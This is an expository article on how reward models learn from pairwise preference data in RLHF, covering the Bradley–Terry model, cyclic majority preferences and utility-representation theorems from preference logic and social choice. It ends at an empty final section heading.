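# Cyclic preferences in reward-model training data, and whether a learned reward can be a utility function

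## What is a preference relation, and how does a reward model learn from one?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for better answers. Companies use reward models to train language models for qualities that no program can check, such as tact or clarity. The network learns to assign rewards from comparisons in which a person (or another AI system) looks at two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Logicians and economists call a collection of such judgments a preference relation. They worked out long before language models existed that numbers can represent a preference relation only if it has certain formal properties, which people's judgments do not always have.

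The prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty" might receive three responses, the usual term for candidate answers. Response A explains correctly, in one flat paragraph, how rivers wash minerals out of rock and carry them to the sea. Response B tells this as the story of a raindrop's adventures. It is charming but a page long, and it contains a small mistake. Response C is two fairly cheerful sentences that get much of the science wrong. From best to worst, the order on accuracy is A, B, C; on liveliness it is B, C, A; and on brevity it is C, A, B.

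### From comparisons to a trained language model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those responses. Then the contractors ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model produced responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards responses with higher scores.

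Contractors in that project ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine splits into 36 pairs, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Pairs taken from one person's ranking cannot form a cycle, because the ranking orders the responses from best to worst. Cycles can enter only when raters (the people who judge which of two responses is better) see pairs separately, or when the data mix several people's rankings of the same responses. Separate pairs are common. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, describes interfaces where a rater compares two responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle, and others with an eight-point scale and no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce the answer to which response won before they train on it.

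To get from wins to scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce wins. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The model assumes that the probability of A beating B is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into one half. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

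Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the model predicts that A wins two comparisons in three. Now a label comes in. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.67, about 0.40. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.33, about 1.10. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, which widens the gap after a win for A and narrows it after a win for B. The strength of each push equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen (0.33 after a win for A, 0.67 after a win for B). With two wins for A to every one for B, the pushes nearly cancel at a gap of 0.7 and cancel exactly at ln 2, about 0.693. This is the log-odds of choosing A, ln(p / (1 − p)) with p = 2/3. *From Approximation to Emergence*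 (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to the sea question would not change any prediction. The comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the comparisons also don't determine how the score of a response about the sea compares with that of a response about tax law.

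In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model to maximize average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the known solution, in which the ideal trained model produces each response with its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the old model was as likely to write A as B, a reward gap of 0.7 in A's favour makes A twice as likely as B when β = 1, and about 1,100 times as likely when β = 0.1. Small differences in score can therefore make the model almost certain to write one response rather than the other, so it matters whether those differences correspond to anything in the raters' judgments.

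Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and uses β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one as the score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that methods that learn from whole rankings, or that add up weighted scores for several qualities, still decide between responses by one number.

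RLHF is now only part of this kind of training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes an eight-stage recipe in which RLHF comes last. Earlier stages train reasoning and coding, where programs can check the answers, and RLHF is used for the open-ended qualities they can't check. The RLHF stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

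### Relations and their properties

A binary relation on a set of responses is a set of ordered pairs of those responses. Someone who judges the three responses on accuracy alone has the strict preference relation {(A, B), (B, C), (A, C)}. The pair (A, B) means that A is better than B, written A ≻ B.

It is often easier to start from weak preference, A ≽ B, which means "A is at least as good as B", and define the other relations from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) does. Strict preference, A ≻ B, then means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ~ B, means that both hold, so the rater has judged the two equally good. If neither holds, the rater has no preference but is not indifferent either, and the relation is incomplete. This can happen when a rater cannot weigh accuracy against charm and so reaches no verdict.

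Four properties carry most of the theory.

| Property | What it requires | A failure among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Of any two responses, at least one is at least as good as the other | The rater cannot say whether A is better than C, worse, or equally good |
| Asymmetric | A ≻ B rules out B ≻ A | The rater picks A over B in the morning and B over A in the afternoon, and both pairs go into the relation |
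| Transitive | A ≻ B and B ≻ C together imply A ≻ C, and likewise for ≽ | The rater prefers A to B and B to C, but finds A and C equally good |
| Acyclic | No chain of strict preferences returns to its start | The rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |

Asymmetry is usually part of what "better" means, so a rater who reverses a judgment has changed their mind, made a mistake, or chosen partly at random. Theorists consider the other properties more open to dispute. One of the two systems in philosopher Sören Halldén's 1957 work, a founding text of preference logic, assumes asymmetry and transitivity but leaves completeness optional, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025).

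Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. An asymmetric and transitive relation cannot contain a cycle, since A ≻ B and B ≻ C would give A ≻ C, which rules out C ≻ A. But the rater in the transitivity row of the table violates transitivity without creating a cycle. This usually happens through ties, because indifference can fail to be transitive even for sensible people. The classic example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Someone who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

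Forced choices rule out this middle case. If a rater must pick a winner once in each of the three pairs, there are eight possible sets of answers. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. In such data, any failure of transitivity among three responses is therefore a cycle.

A rater can give cyclic answers when different qualities decide different pairs. For example, a rater might compare responses on accuracy, brevity and liveliness, and prefer whichever wins on two of the three. If A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and liveliness, and C beats A on liveliness and brevity, the rater's preferences form a cycle even though there is a reason for each judgment.

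### Whose preferences?

A sentence like "the reward model learned that people prefer A to B" can confuse three preference relations. The first is that of a single rater. The second is the majority relation, in which A ranks above B when more than half of the raters, or of the judgments, favour A. The third is given by the trained model's scores, and in it A is at least as good as B exactly when r(A) ≥ r(B).

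The score relation ranks responses by the numbers the reward model assigns them, so it is complete and transitive whatever the training data were like. If a developer checks a trained reward model on thousands of triples of responses and finds no cycle, the result gives no information about the raters, because the scores would contain no cycle even if the raters' preferences did.

The majority relation can be cyclic even when every rater's preferences are transitive. Suppose Ann judges the sea responses only on accuracy, Ben only on liveliness and Cem only on brevity. From best to worst, Ann ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cem ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cem outvote Ben to put A above B, Ann and Ben outvote Cem to put B above C, and Ben and Cem outvote Ann to put C above A.

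Real raters also disagree. The contractors who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement is surely carelessness, but some may not be. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that answers in a mathematics dataset are, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. A scalar reward model, which scores each response separately with a single number, does not take the rater's identity as an input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the choice of the Bradley–Terry model for a mixed group of raters as an assumption about social choice, meaning how to combine many people's rankings into one. On that view, the fitted score depends on which comparisons the developers sampled and which loss function they chose,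 and there is no neutral "human preference" behind it.

The data determine a set of probabilities. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define the conditional preference distribution, which gives the probability, for a given prompt and pair of responses, that one response is preferred over the other in the data. This distribution exists whether or not it comes from underlying scores. They prove that if some assignment of scores does reproduce it, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss recovers those probabilities, provided that the model is flexible enough and there is enough data.

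### The cycle with probability 2/3

With Ann, Ben and Cem as the raters, and each of them judging every pair equally often, the probabilities are

P(A ≻ B) = P(B ≻ C) = P(C ≻ A) = 2/3.

A single rater could produce the same figures. Dora has no fixed ranking. She judges each comparison by accuracy, liveliness or brevity, whichever strikes her first, and each does so equally often. She too picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Once the developers have removed the raters' names from the labels, nobody can tell from these frequencies whether they came from three people with fixed, conflicting rankings or from one person whose criterion changes between comparisons.

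No assignment of scores reproduces this pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B more than half the time only if r(A) exceeds r(B). Likewise, r(B) must exceed r(C), and r(C) must exceed r(A), so r(A) would have to exceed itself. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this kind of cycle as its example of what a model with a single reward cannot capture. Training will not produce an error, though, because the loss still has a minimum (equal scores for all three responses, if every pair is equally frequent). The language model then trains on the resulting scores.

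One number per response can reproduce the comparisons in a weaker or a stricter sense. The weaker sense requires only that the better response of each pair get the higher number, which is possible for a finite set of responses exactly when weak preference is complete and transitive. The stricter sense also requires the numbers to give the right probability that one response is preferred to the other.

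## Which preference relations can a utility function represent?

A utility function assigns each response A a real number u(A) such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). If the set of responses is finite or countable, such a function exists exactly when ≽ is complete and transitive. A set is countable if its members can be put on a numbered list, even an endless one.

### Any scores define a complete and transitive relation

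Suppose a utility function u represents the relation ≽. For any A and B, u(A) and u(B) are real numbers, so one is at least as large as the other. Therefore A ≽ B or B ≽ A, and the relation is complete. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(C). It follows that u(A) ≥ u(C), so A ≽ C, and the relation is also transitive.

A scalar reward model ranks responses by their scores, so its ranking never contains a cycle, even when the training data do. Matching the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible, so every scalar reward model gets at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

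### Building the scores by counting

We can turn a complete and transitive relation on a finite set into scores by counting: let u(X) be the number of responses that X is at least as good as, including X itself. Suppose Ann, who ranks the sea responses A, B, C on accuracy, gets a fourth response D and finds it exactly as accurate as B. Then A is at least as good as all four responses, so it scores 4. B and D are each at least as good as B, C and D, so they both score 3. C is at least as good as only itself, so it scores 1.

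To see that this always works, suppose first that A ≽ B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so u(A) ≥ u(B). Now suppose that A ≽ B fails. By completeness B ≻ A, so B's count includes everything in A's count, plus B itself, which A's count leaves out. This gives u(B) > u(A). Therefore A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B).

The same count gives every response in the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A a score of 2, since each is at least as good as itself and one other. The scores are equal even though the rater strictly prefers one response in every pair.

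On an infinite set, the count may be infinite. We can avoid this by putting the responses on a numbered list and giving them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. A's score is then the total weight of the responses that A is at least as good as. This total never exceeds 1, and the earlier proof still works because B still adds a positive amount to its own score. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) instead scores the responses one at a time. Each new response goes above all the earlier ones, below them all, or between two of them, and responses the rater finds equally good share a score. There is always an unused fraction between two different scores, so the earlier scores never have to change.

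This theorem applies to text. A response is a finite string of characters, and we can list every such string by starting with those of length one, then those of length two, and so on. If the developers cap the length, the set of responses is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process and generate) and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible responses.

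The theorem fixes only the order of the scores. Ann's 4, 3, 3 and 1 could also be 100, 3, 3 and −7, which is why economists call such a function ordinal. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, but a preference relation alone doesn't determine their size. Developers get the gaps from choice probabilities, which must meet their own conditions.

### The same theorem for strict preference

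Fishburn starts from strict preference, ≻. In his formulation, a utility function exists on a countable set exactly when ≻ is asymmetric and negatively transitive. Negative transitivity means that if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. Equivalently, if A ≻ C, then any third response B must be worse than A or better than C.

This restates the earlier theorem, with A ≽ B meaning that B is not better than A. Asymmetry means that two responses are never each better than the other, so at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds, and ≽ is complete. Negative transitivity means that C ≽ B and B ≽ A together imply C ≽ A, so ≽ is transitive.

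Negative transitivity is a stronger assumption about people's preferences than it seems. Fishburn's example is someone who thinks about $1,000 is the right sum for a project. This person prefers $955 to $950, but has no sure preference between $950 and $1,080, or between $955 and $1,080. Negative transitivity would require $1,080 to be either worse than $955 or better than $950. Fishburn counts every pair without a strict preference as indifferent, whether the person finds the two options equal, is unsure, or thinks they can't be compared. Under that convention a relation can't be incomplete, and this kind of hesitation violates negative transitivity instead.

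### Where completeness and transitivity are not enough

The theorem fails on uncountable sets, such as the real numbers, whose members cannot all be put in a numbered list. The standard counterexample is lexicographic preference, which orders options as a dictionary orders words, by one feature first and by the next only to break ties. Suppose a response's accuracy can be any real number a, and there is a plain and a lively response at each level of accuracy. The rater prefers the more accurate response, however small the difference, and if two responses are equally accurate, prefers the lively one. This relation is complete and transitive.

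Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short proof that this preference relation has no utility function. If it had one, then for each real number a, the lively version would score higher than the plain one, and the two scores would be the ends of an interval. If b is greater than a, even the plain version at b scores higher than the lively version at a, so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a. Each interval contains a fraction, and the intervals don't overlap, so every real number would have a different fraction. This is impossible because there are only countably many fractions but uncountably many real numbers.

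Theorems for uncountable sets therefore add a condition. Gérard Debreu's theorems of the 1950s assume continuity, which means roughly that a small enough change to either option never reverses a strict preference. Lexicographic preference violates this, since the slightest loss of accuracy can turn the better response into the worse one. Fishburn gives a condition that, together with completeness and transitivity, is necessary and sufficient. Some countable set of options must contain, whenever A ≻ B and neither belongs to the set, an option ranked strictly between them.

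For text, neither condition is necessary. A rater who scores accuracy in whole points and liveliness from 0 to 1, and who uses liveliness only to break ties in accuracy, has the utility function 2 × accuracy + liveliness. If accuracy could be any fraction, no fixed weight on accuracy would work, because two responses could differ in accuracy by too little to outweigh a difference in liveliness. The theorem still guarantees a utility function, because there are only countably many responses.

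That guarantee does not establish whether a neural network could learn the function from a realistic amount of data, and a function that jumps at every tiny change in accuracy may be hard to learn. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, argues that the existence of a utility function is a crude test of how easy a preference is to represent. He instead measures this by how concisely an ordered set of yes-or-no criteria can express the preference.

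### What survives when an axiom fails

No utility function can fully represent an incomplete or intransitive relation, but a numerical function can still preserve part of it. The table lists five weaker conditions and what each guarantees on a finite set.

| Relation | Condition | What the numbers do |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | No chain of strict preferences returns to its start | A ≻ B implies u(A) > u(B) |
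| Suzumura-consistent | No chain of weak preferences that returns to its start contains a strict one | A ≻ B implies u(A) > u(B), and A ≽ B implies u(A) ≥ u(B) |
| Strict partial order | ≻ is asymmetric and transitive | A ≻ B exactly when every one of several functions scores A above B |
| Interval order | No response is better than itself; if A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B | Each response has an interval, and A ≻ B exactly when A's interval lies wholly above B's |
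| Semiorder | An interval order in which, if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, every D satisfies A ≻ D or D ≻ C | A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + 1 |

### One-way scores for acyclic preferences

An acyclic relation always has a one-way utility, in which the better response of every compared pair gets the higher score. On a finite set, we can construct one by starting from any response and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current response. Because there are no cycles, we never return to an earlier response, so we must eventually reach one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest, giving the next highest score each time. We remove each response before the ones it beats, so it gets a higher score than they do. Conversely, a relation with a cycle has no one-way utility, for the reason already given.

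The rater's preferences can no longer be recovered from the scores. Suppose a rater has compared only A with B and C with D, and prefers A to B and C to D. Of the 24 ways to rank the four responses, six are consistent with both preferences, and A ranks above C in three of those and below C in the other three. A reward model trained on the two comparisons will still score all four responses, but because the rater never compared A with C, the order it gives them reflects how the network generalizes.

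*Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (Szpilrajn, 1930) proves the classical result that any strict partial order, even on an infinite set, extends to a ranking without ties. The main step takes two responses X and Y that the relation leaves unordered and puts X above Y. To keep the relation transitive, X and everything above it must then also go above Y and everything below it. This creates no cycle, because Y was not already above X. On a finite set, repeating the step eventually orders every pair. For infinite sets, Fishburn's version of the proof uses Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice. *Order Extension and Szpilrajn's Theorem* (Zeller and Stevens, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of a version that allows ties.

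An acyclic relation need not be a partial order, but adding A ≻ C wherever a chain of preferences leads from A down to C makes it one. Lahiri (2002) uses this in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura’s Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* to prove that an asymmetric relation on a finite set can be extended to a ranking without ties exactly when it is acyclic. Since any ranking of a countable set has a utility function, acyclic relations on countable sets have one-way utilities too, a result Fishburn leaves as an exercise.

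### Keeping the ties

A one-way utility doesn't have to give tied responses equal scores. Suppose a rater finds A and B equally good and B and C equally good, but prefers A to C. Any scores with u(A) > u(C) respect the one strict preference. If tied responses must also get equal scores, no scores work, because the ties require u(A) = u(B) = u(C), which contradicts u(A) > u(C).

In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura found a necessary and sufficient condition for extending a relation to a complete and transitive one that keeps all its weak and strict preferences. The condition, called consistency, is that a chain of weak preferences from A₁ down to Aₙ always rules out Aₙ ≻ A₁. The rater just described violates it, because C ≽ B and B ≽ A, yet A ≻ C. Bossert and Suzumura (2006), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, describe consistency as the weakest coherence property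 that leaves any hope of compatibility with a complete and transitive relation.

For a finite set, we can prove sufficiency by grouping responses that must have the same score. A and B belong in the same group if a chain of weak preferences leads from A to B and another leads back. Because the preferences are consistent, no group contains a strict preference. The groups can't form a cycle, since any groups in a cycle would have been merged into one. We can therefore remove the groups from the top down, as with single responses, and give each a lower score than the one before.

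Consistency is weaker than transitivity only when comparisons are missing. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C but has never compared A with C, the relation is not transitive, but it is consistent, and the scores 3, 2 and 1 fit it. Once every pair has a verdict, the two conditions are equivalent. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C but not A ≽ C, completeness gives C ≻ A, which closes a chain of weak preferences with a strict one, and consistency forbids that. So a developer who collects a verdict on every pair, allows ties, and wants the scores to preserve those ties needs full transitivity.

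### Several scores that must agree

Some raters have good reasons for declining to choose. Let A be the accurate but flat explanation of why the sea is salty and B the charming story. Let A′ and B′ be the same texts with a spelling mistake added to each. A rater who cannot weigh accuracy against charm prefers A to A′ and B to B′, and may have no preference in any of the other four pairs.

These preferences form a strict partial order, but no single utility function represents them exactly. Because the rater has no preference between B and A or between B and A′, B would need the same score as both, yet A must score higher than A′. Two functions can represent the preferences together if one response counts as better only when both functions score it higher. One function ranks the responses by accuracy first, giving A, A′, B, B′, and the other ranks them by charm first, giving B, B′, A, A′.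 Both score each response above its version with spelling mistakes, but they order every other pair differently, so together they reproduce the rater's preferences and leave the same pairs unranked.

Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of functions that represent it in this way. The spelling example has dimension two. Szpilrajn's theorem implies that every strict partial order has such a representation. If the order leaves X and Y unranked, one total extension ranks X above Y and another ranks Y above X, so the set of all total extensions differ on exactly the pairs that the original order leaves unranked.

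Using several utility functions instead of one does not make a cycle representable. If A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, each function u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. The rater from the previous section also used several rankings, based on accuracy, brevity and liveliness, but preferred whichever response ranked higher on at least two of the three. This majority rule can produce cycles, which would be impossible if the rater preferred a response only when it ranked higher on all three.

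### Thresholds and intervals

In the example of the thousand cups of coffee, the problem is that the person cannot detect small differences, not that their criteria conflict. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive and gave axioms for such relations. He showed that they can be represented by a utility function together with a just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in utility that a person can detect, which may vary with the level of utility. Fishburn reports that Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that on finite sets this threshold can be the same at every level, so that A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + 1.

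For a drinker who notices only differences of more than 50 grains of sugar, u is minus the number of grains, divided by 50. Neighbouring cups differ by 0.02, far below the threshold of 1, and the first and last differ by almost 20. A utility function with the same threshold can also represent a rater who finds A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. If A, B and C score 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, each neighbouring pair differs by less than 1, while A scores 1.6 more than C. The rater reports ties between responses with different scores because the differences are below the threshold.

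A single threshold requires the rater to discriminate equally well everywhere. Fishburn warns that this can fail when people have an ideal point and options lie on both sides of it. For example, a rater who wants answers of about 100 words might prefer 90 words to 75 and 75 to 60, but be unable to say whether 130 words is better or worse than any of those. With a threshold of 1, the 90-word answer would have to score more than 2 above the 60-word answer, so no score for the 130-word answer could be within 1 of both.

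Intervals can represent these preferences if one answer counts as better than another when its interval lies entirely above the other's. The three shorter answers can have the intervals 5 to 6, 3 to 4 and 1 to 2. The 130-word answer can have the interval 1.5 to 5.5, which overlaps all the others, so that answer is neither better nor worse than any of them. Fishburn proved that every interval order on a countable set has such a representation. One might read the length of an interval as vagueness about how good a response is.

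Intervals cannot represent the spelling-mistake preferences. Since A ≻ A′ and B ≻ B′, an interval order would require A ≻ B′ or B ≻ A′, but the rater holds neither preference. That example needed two functions because vagueness along one scale cannot explain a refusal to trade accuracy against charm.

### Long cycles and cycles of three

To test whether data have a one-way utility, a developer has to check for cycles of any length. If raters have compared every pair and there are no ties, checking for cycles of length three is enough.

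If there is a strict preference between every two responses, any cycle of more than three contains a cycle of three. In the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, either D ≻ B, which gives the cycle B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B, or B ≻ D, which gives A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ A. A longer cycle can be shortened by comparing its second response with its last. If the second is preferred, then the first, second and last form a cycle of three, because the last is preferred to the first. If the last is preferred, dropping the first response leaves a cycle shorter by one, and the comparison can be repeated until a cycle of three is found.

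The proof uses a comparison between two responses that are not adjacent in the cycle, and the data may not contain it. Suppose raters have made only four comparisons, with the results A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ D and D ≻ A. Any three of these responses include either A and C or B and D, which nobody has compared, so there is no cycle of three. There is still no one-way utility, since u(A) would have to exceed itself. The same is true if raters judge A and C to be tied, and B and D to be tied.

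Checking triples is therefore reliable for a small set in which raters have compared every pair, such as nine responses with their 84 triples. In a large dataset where each response appears in only a few comparisons, this check may miss longer cycles when there are no cycles of three. The removal procedure for acyclic relations works in both cases. If every remaining response loses to another remaining response, there is a cycle among them. If the procedure removes every response, it has produced a set of scores.

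### Majority preferences and reward models

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply this kind of reasoning to the majority relation. They define a reward model as capturing a population's preferences if r(A) > r(B) whenever more than half of the people prefer A to B. Their Theorem 2.1 states that, for any finite set of at least three responses with no 50–50 splits, some reward model captures the preferences exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle (a cycle in the majority relation). Ann, Ben and Cem's preferences about the sea responses contain such a cycle, so no reward model captures them.

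"Captures" means that the one-way condition holds with "more than half prefer A to B" in place of A ≻ B, so the theorem is an instance of the result for acyclic relations. Liu and colleagues prove the harder direction by ordering the responses so that each beats the next. If there are no cycles, each response also beats every later one, so scores that decrease along this order capture the majority preferences.

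The assumption of no even splits is stronger than necessary for the equivalence, because removing unbeaten responses one by one also works when some pairs have no majority. The assumption is necessary for a companion result, that any Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three responses. A majority cycle of four responses, A, B, C and D, with even splits between A and C and between B and D, is a counterexample without it. When there are no even splits, the scores determine the majority relation. If r(A) > r(B), most people must prefer A, since otherwise most would prefer B and B would have the higher score.

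Because the definition requires so little of a reward model, the negative half of the theorem rules out every way of giving each response one number, with or without the Bradley–Terry formula. For the same reason, the positive half guarantees little. If 51% of people prefer A to B, 51% prefer B to C and 51% prefer A to C, the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent the majority preferences, and would still do so if all three figures were 99%.

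## What must choice probabilities satisfy for a scalar reward to fit them?

A Bradley–Terry reward model has to reproduce how often raters pick A over B. People often choose differently when they see the same pair again. In a 1969 passage that Regenwetter and Dana quote, the psychologist Tversky concluded from this that preference should be defined probabilistically.

Let p(A, B) be the probability that a rater picks A over B. If raters must pick one of the two, p(B, A) = 1 − p(A, B). He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, point out that psychologists usually read this number as one person's chance of picking A, while economists who study demand read it as the share of a population that prefers A. The conditions in this section have the same form on either reading.

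### Four conditions on the probabilities

Three of the conditions are versions of stochastic transitivity, which extends transitivity to probabilities. The fourth uses log-odds, written ℓ(A, B) = ln(p(A, B) / p(B, A)), which change sign when we swap the two responses. The table's last column shows what each condition implies about A and C when raters pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time.

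| Condition | Formula | p(A, C) if p(A, B) = 0.6 and p(B, C) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If p(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A, C) ≥ 1/2 | Above 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | Under the same assumption, p(A, C) is greater than the smaller of p(A, B) and p(B, C), or all three are equal | Above 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Under the same assumption, p(A, C) is at least the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C), and exceeds it if both are above 1/2 | Above 0.8 |
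| Zero cycle sums | ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0, and likewise for every longer loop | Exactly 6/7, about 0.857 |

Weak stochastic transitivity is ordinary transitivity applied to the relation "A beats B at least half the time". That relation is complete when raters have compared every pair, so on a finite set the condition holds exactly when some ranking places every majority winner above the loser and ties every evenly split pair.

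Each condition in the table implies the ones above it. For example, if the cycle sums are zero, then ℓ(A, C) = ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C). When neither term on the right is negative, ℓ(A, C) is at least as large as each of them, which gives strong transitivity.

In the running example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Weak transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least 1/2, but it is 1/3, so the example fails all four conditions. Each of the three log-odds is ln 2, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, about 2.08.

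### When some pairs are harder to compare

Strong transitivity can fail even when everyone agrees about what is better. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo (1969), who showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% when the shapes differed more. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles. Because those two are tied, strong transitivity would require the inmates to pick the larger rectangle equally often against each.

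Small edits to a response have a similar effect. Suppose raters pick the accurate explanation A over its misspelled copy A′ 95% of the time, and split evenly between A′ and the charming story B. Strong transitivity would then require them to pick A over B at least 95% of the time, even though correcting one word should barely affect the choice between accuracy and charm. Economists and psychologists have used examples like this since the 1950s. In one version, a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony, and still cannot choose when the bicycle comes with a bell.

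Moderate transitivity allows for this. He and Natenzon prove that, on a finite set, it holds exactly when the probabilities have the form

p(A, B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)),

where F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x), and d(A, B) measures how different the two options are, and so how hard they are to compare. The measure d must behave like a distance, so d(A, C) can't exceed d(A, B) + d(B, C). This is what produces moderate transitivity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, while the difficulty is at most the sum of the other two difficulties. The ratio for A and C therefore can't be below the smaller of the other two ratios. If d doesn't have to obey this limit, the formula covers all weakly transitive probabilities.

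A scalar reward model has no counterpart to d, because it scores each response separately. There is still a statistical reason to assume strong transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under this assumption the error in estimating the full table of probabilities for n items can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, but that the moderate and weak conditions are too permissive for meaningful estimation.

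### Simple scalability

Bradley–Terry is one of many formulas that turn two scores into a probability. Simple scalability is the assumption they share, that

p(A, B) = F(u(A), u(B)),

where F rises with the first score, falls with the second, and satisfies F(a, b) = 1 − F(b, a). Tversky and Russo proved that, as long as no probability is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to strong transitivity.

One direction is to show that such scores imply strong transitivity. Two equal scores give a probability of 1/2, so A wins at least half the time exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Suppose u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C). Replacing B by A in the comparison with C cannot lower the first score, so p(A, C) ≥ p(B, C). Replacing B by C in the comparison with A cannot raise the second score, so p(A, C) ≥ p(A, B). Hence p(A, C) is at least as large as both p(A, B) and p(B, C), as strong transitivity requires.

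The converse depends on a consequence of strong transitivity: if A beats B more than half the time, A must also do better than B against every other response D. Developers could check this directly. When B usually beats D, it follows from applying the condition in the table to A, B and D. When D usually beats A, applying the same condition to D, A and B shows that D beats B more often than it beats A. If D falls between them, A wins at least half its comparisons with D, and B wins at most half. Tied responses must have identical records against all others, so we can give them the same score and read F off the table of probabilities.

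If choice probabilities violate strong transitivity, therefore, no scalar model that predicts probabilities from scores alone can fit them, whatever formula it uses. There may still be scores that rank the majority winner of each pair above the loser, as there are for A, A′ and B.

Models with random noise are a common special case. Suppose a rater perceives A's value as r(A) plus a random error and B's as r(B) plus another, then picks whichever seems better. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution, the probability that A wins depends only on r(A) − r(B) and increases with it. Normally distributed errors give the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and Gumbel-distributed errors (a skewed bell curve) give Bradley–Terry (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018, *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*). The two models differ only in the curve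 that converts r(A) − r(B) into a probability, which is normal for Thurstone and logistic for Bradley–Terry (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*).

### The cycle-sum criterion

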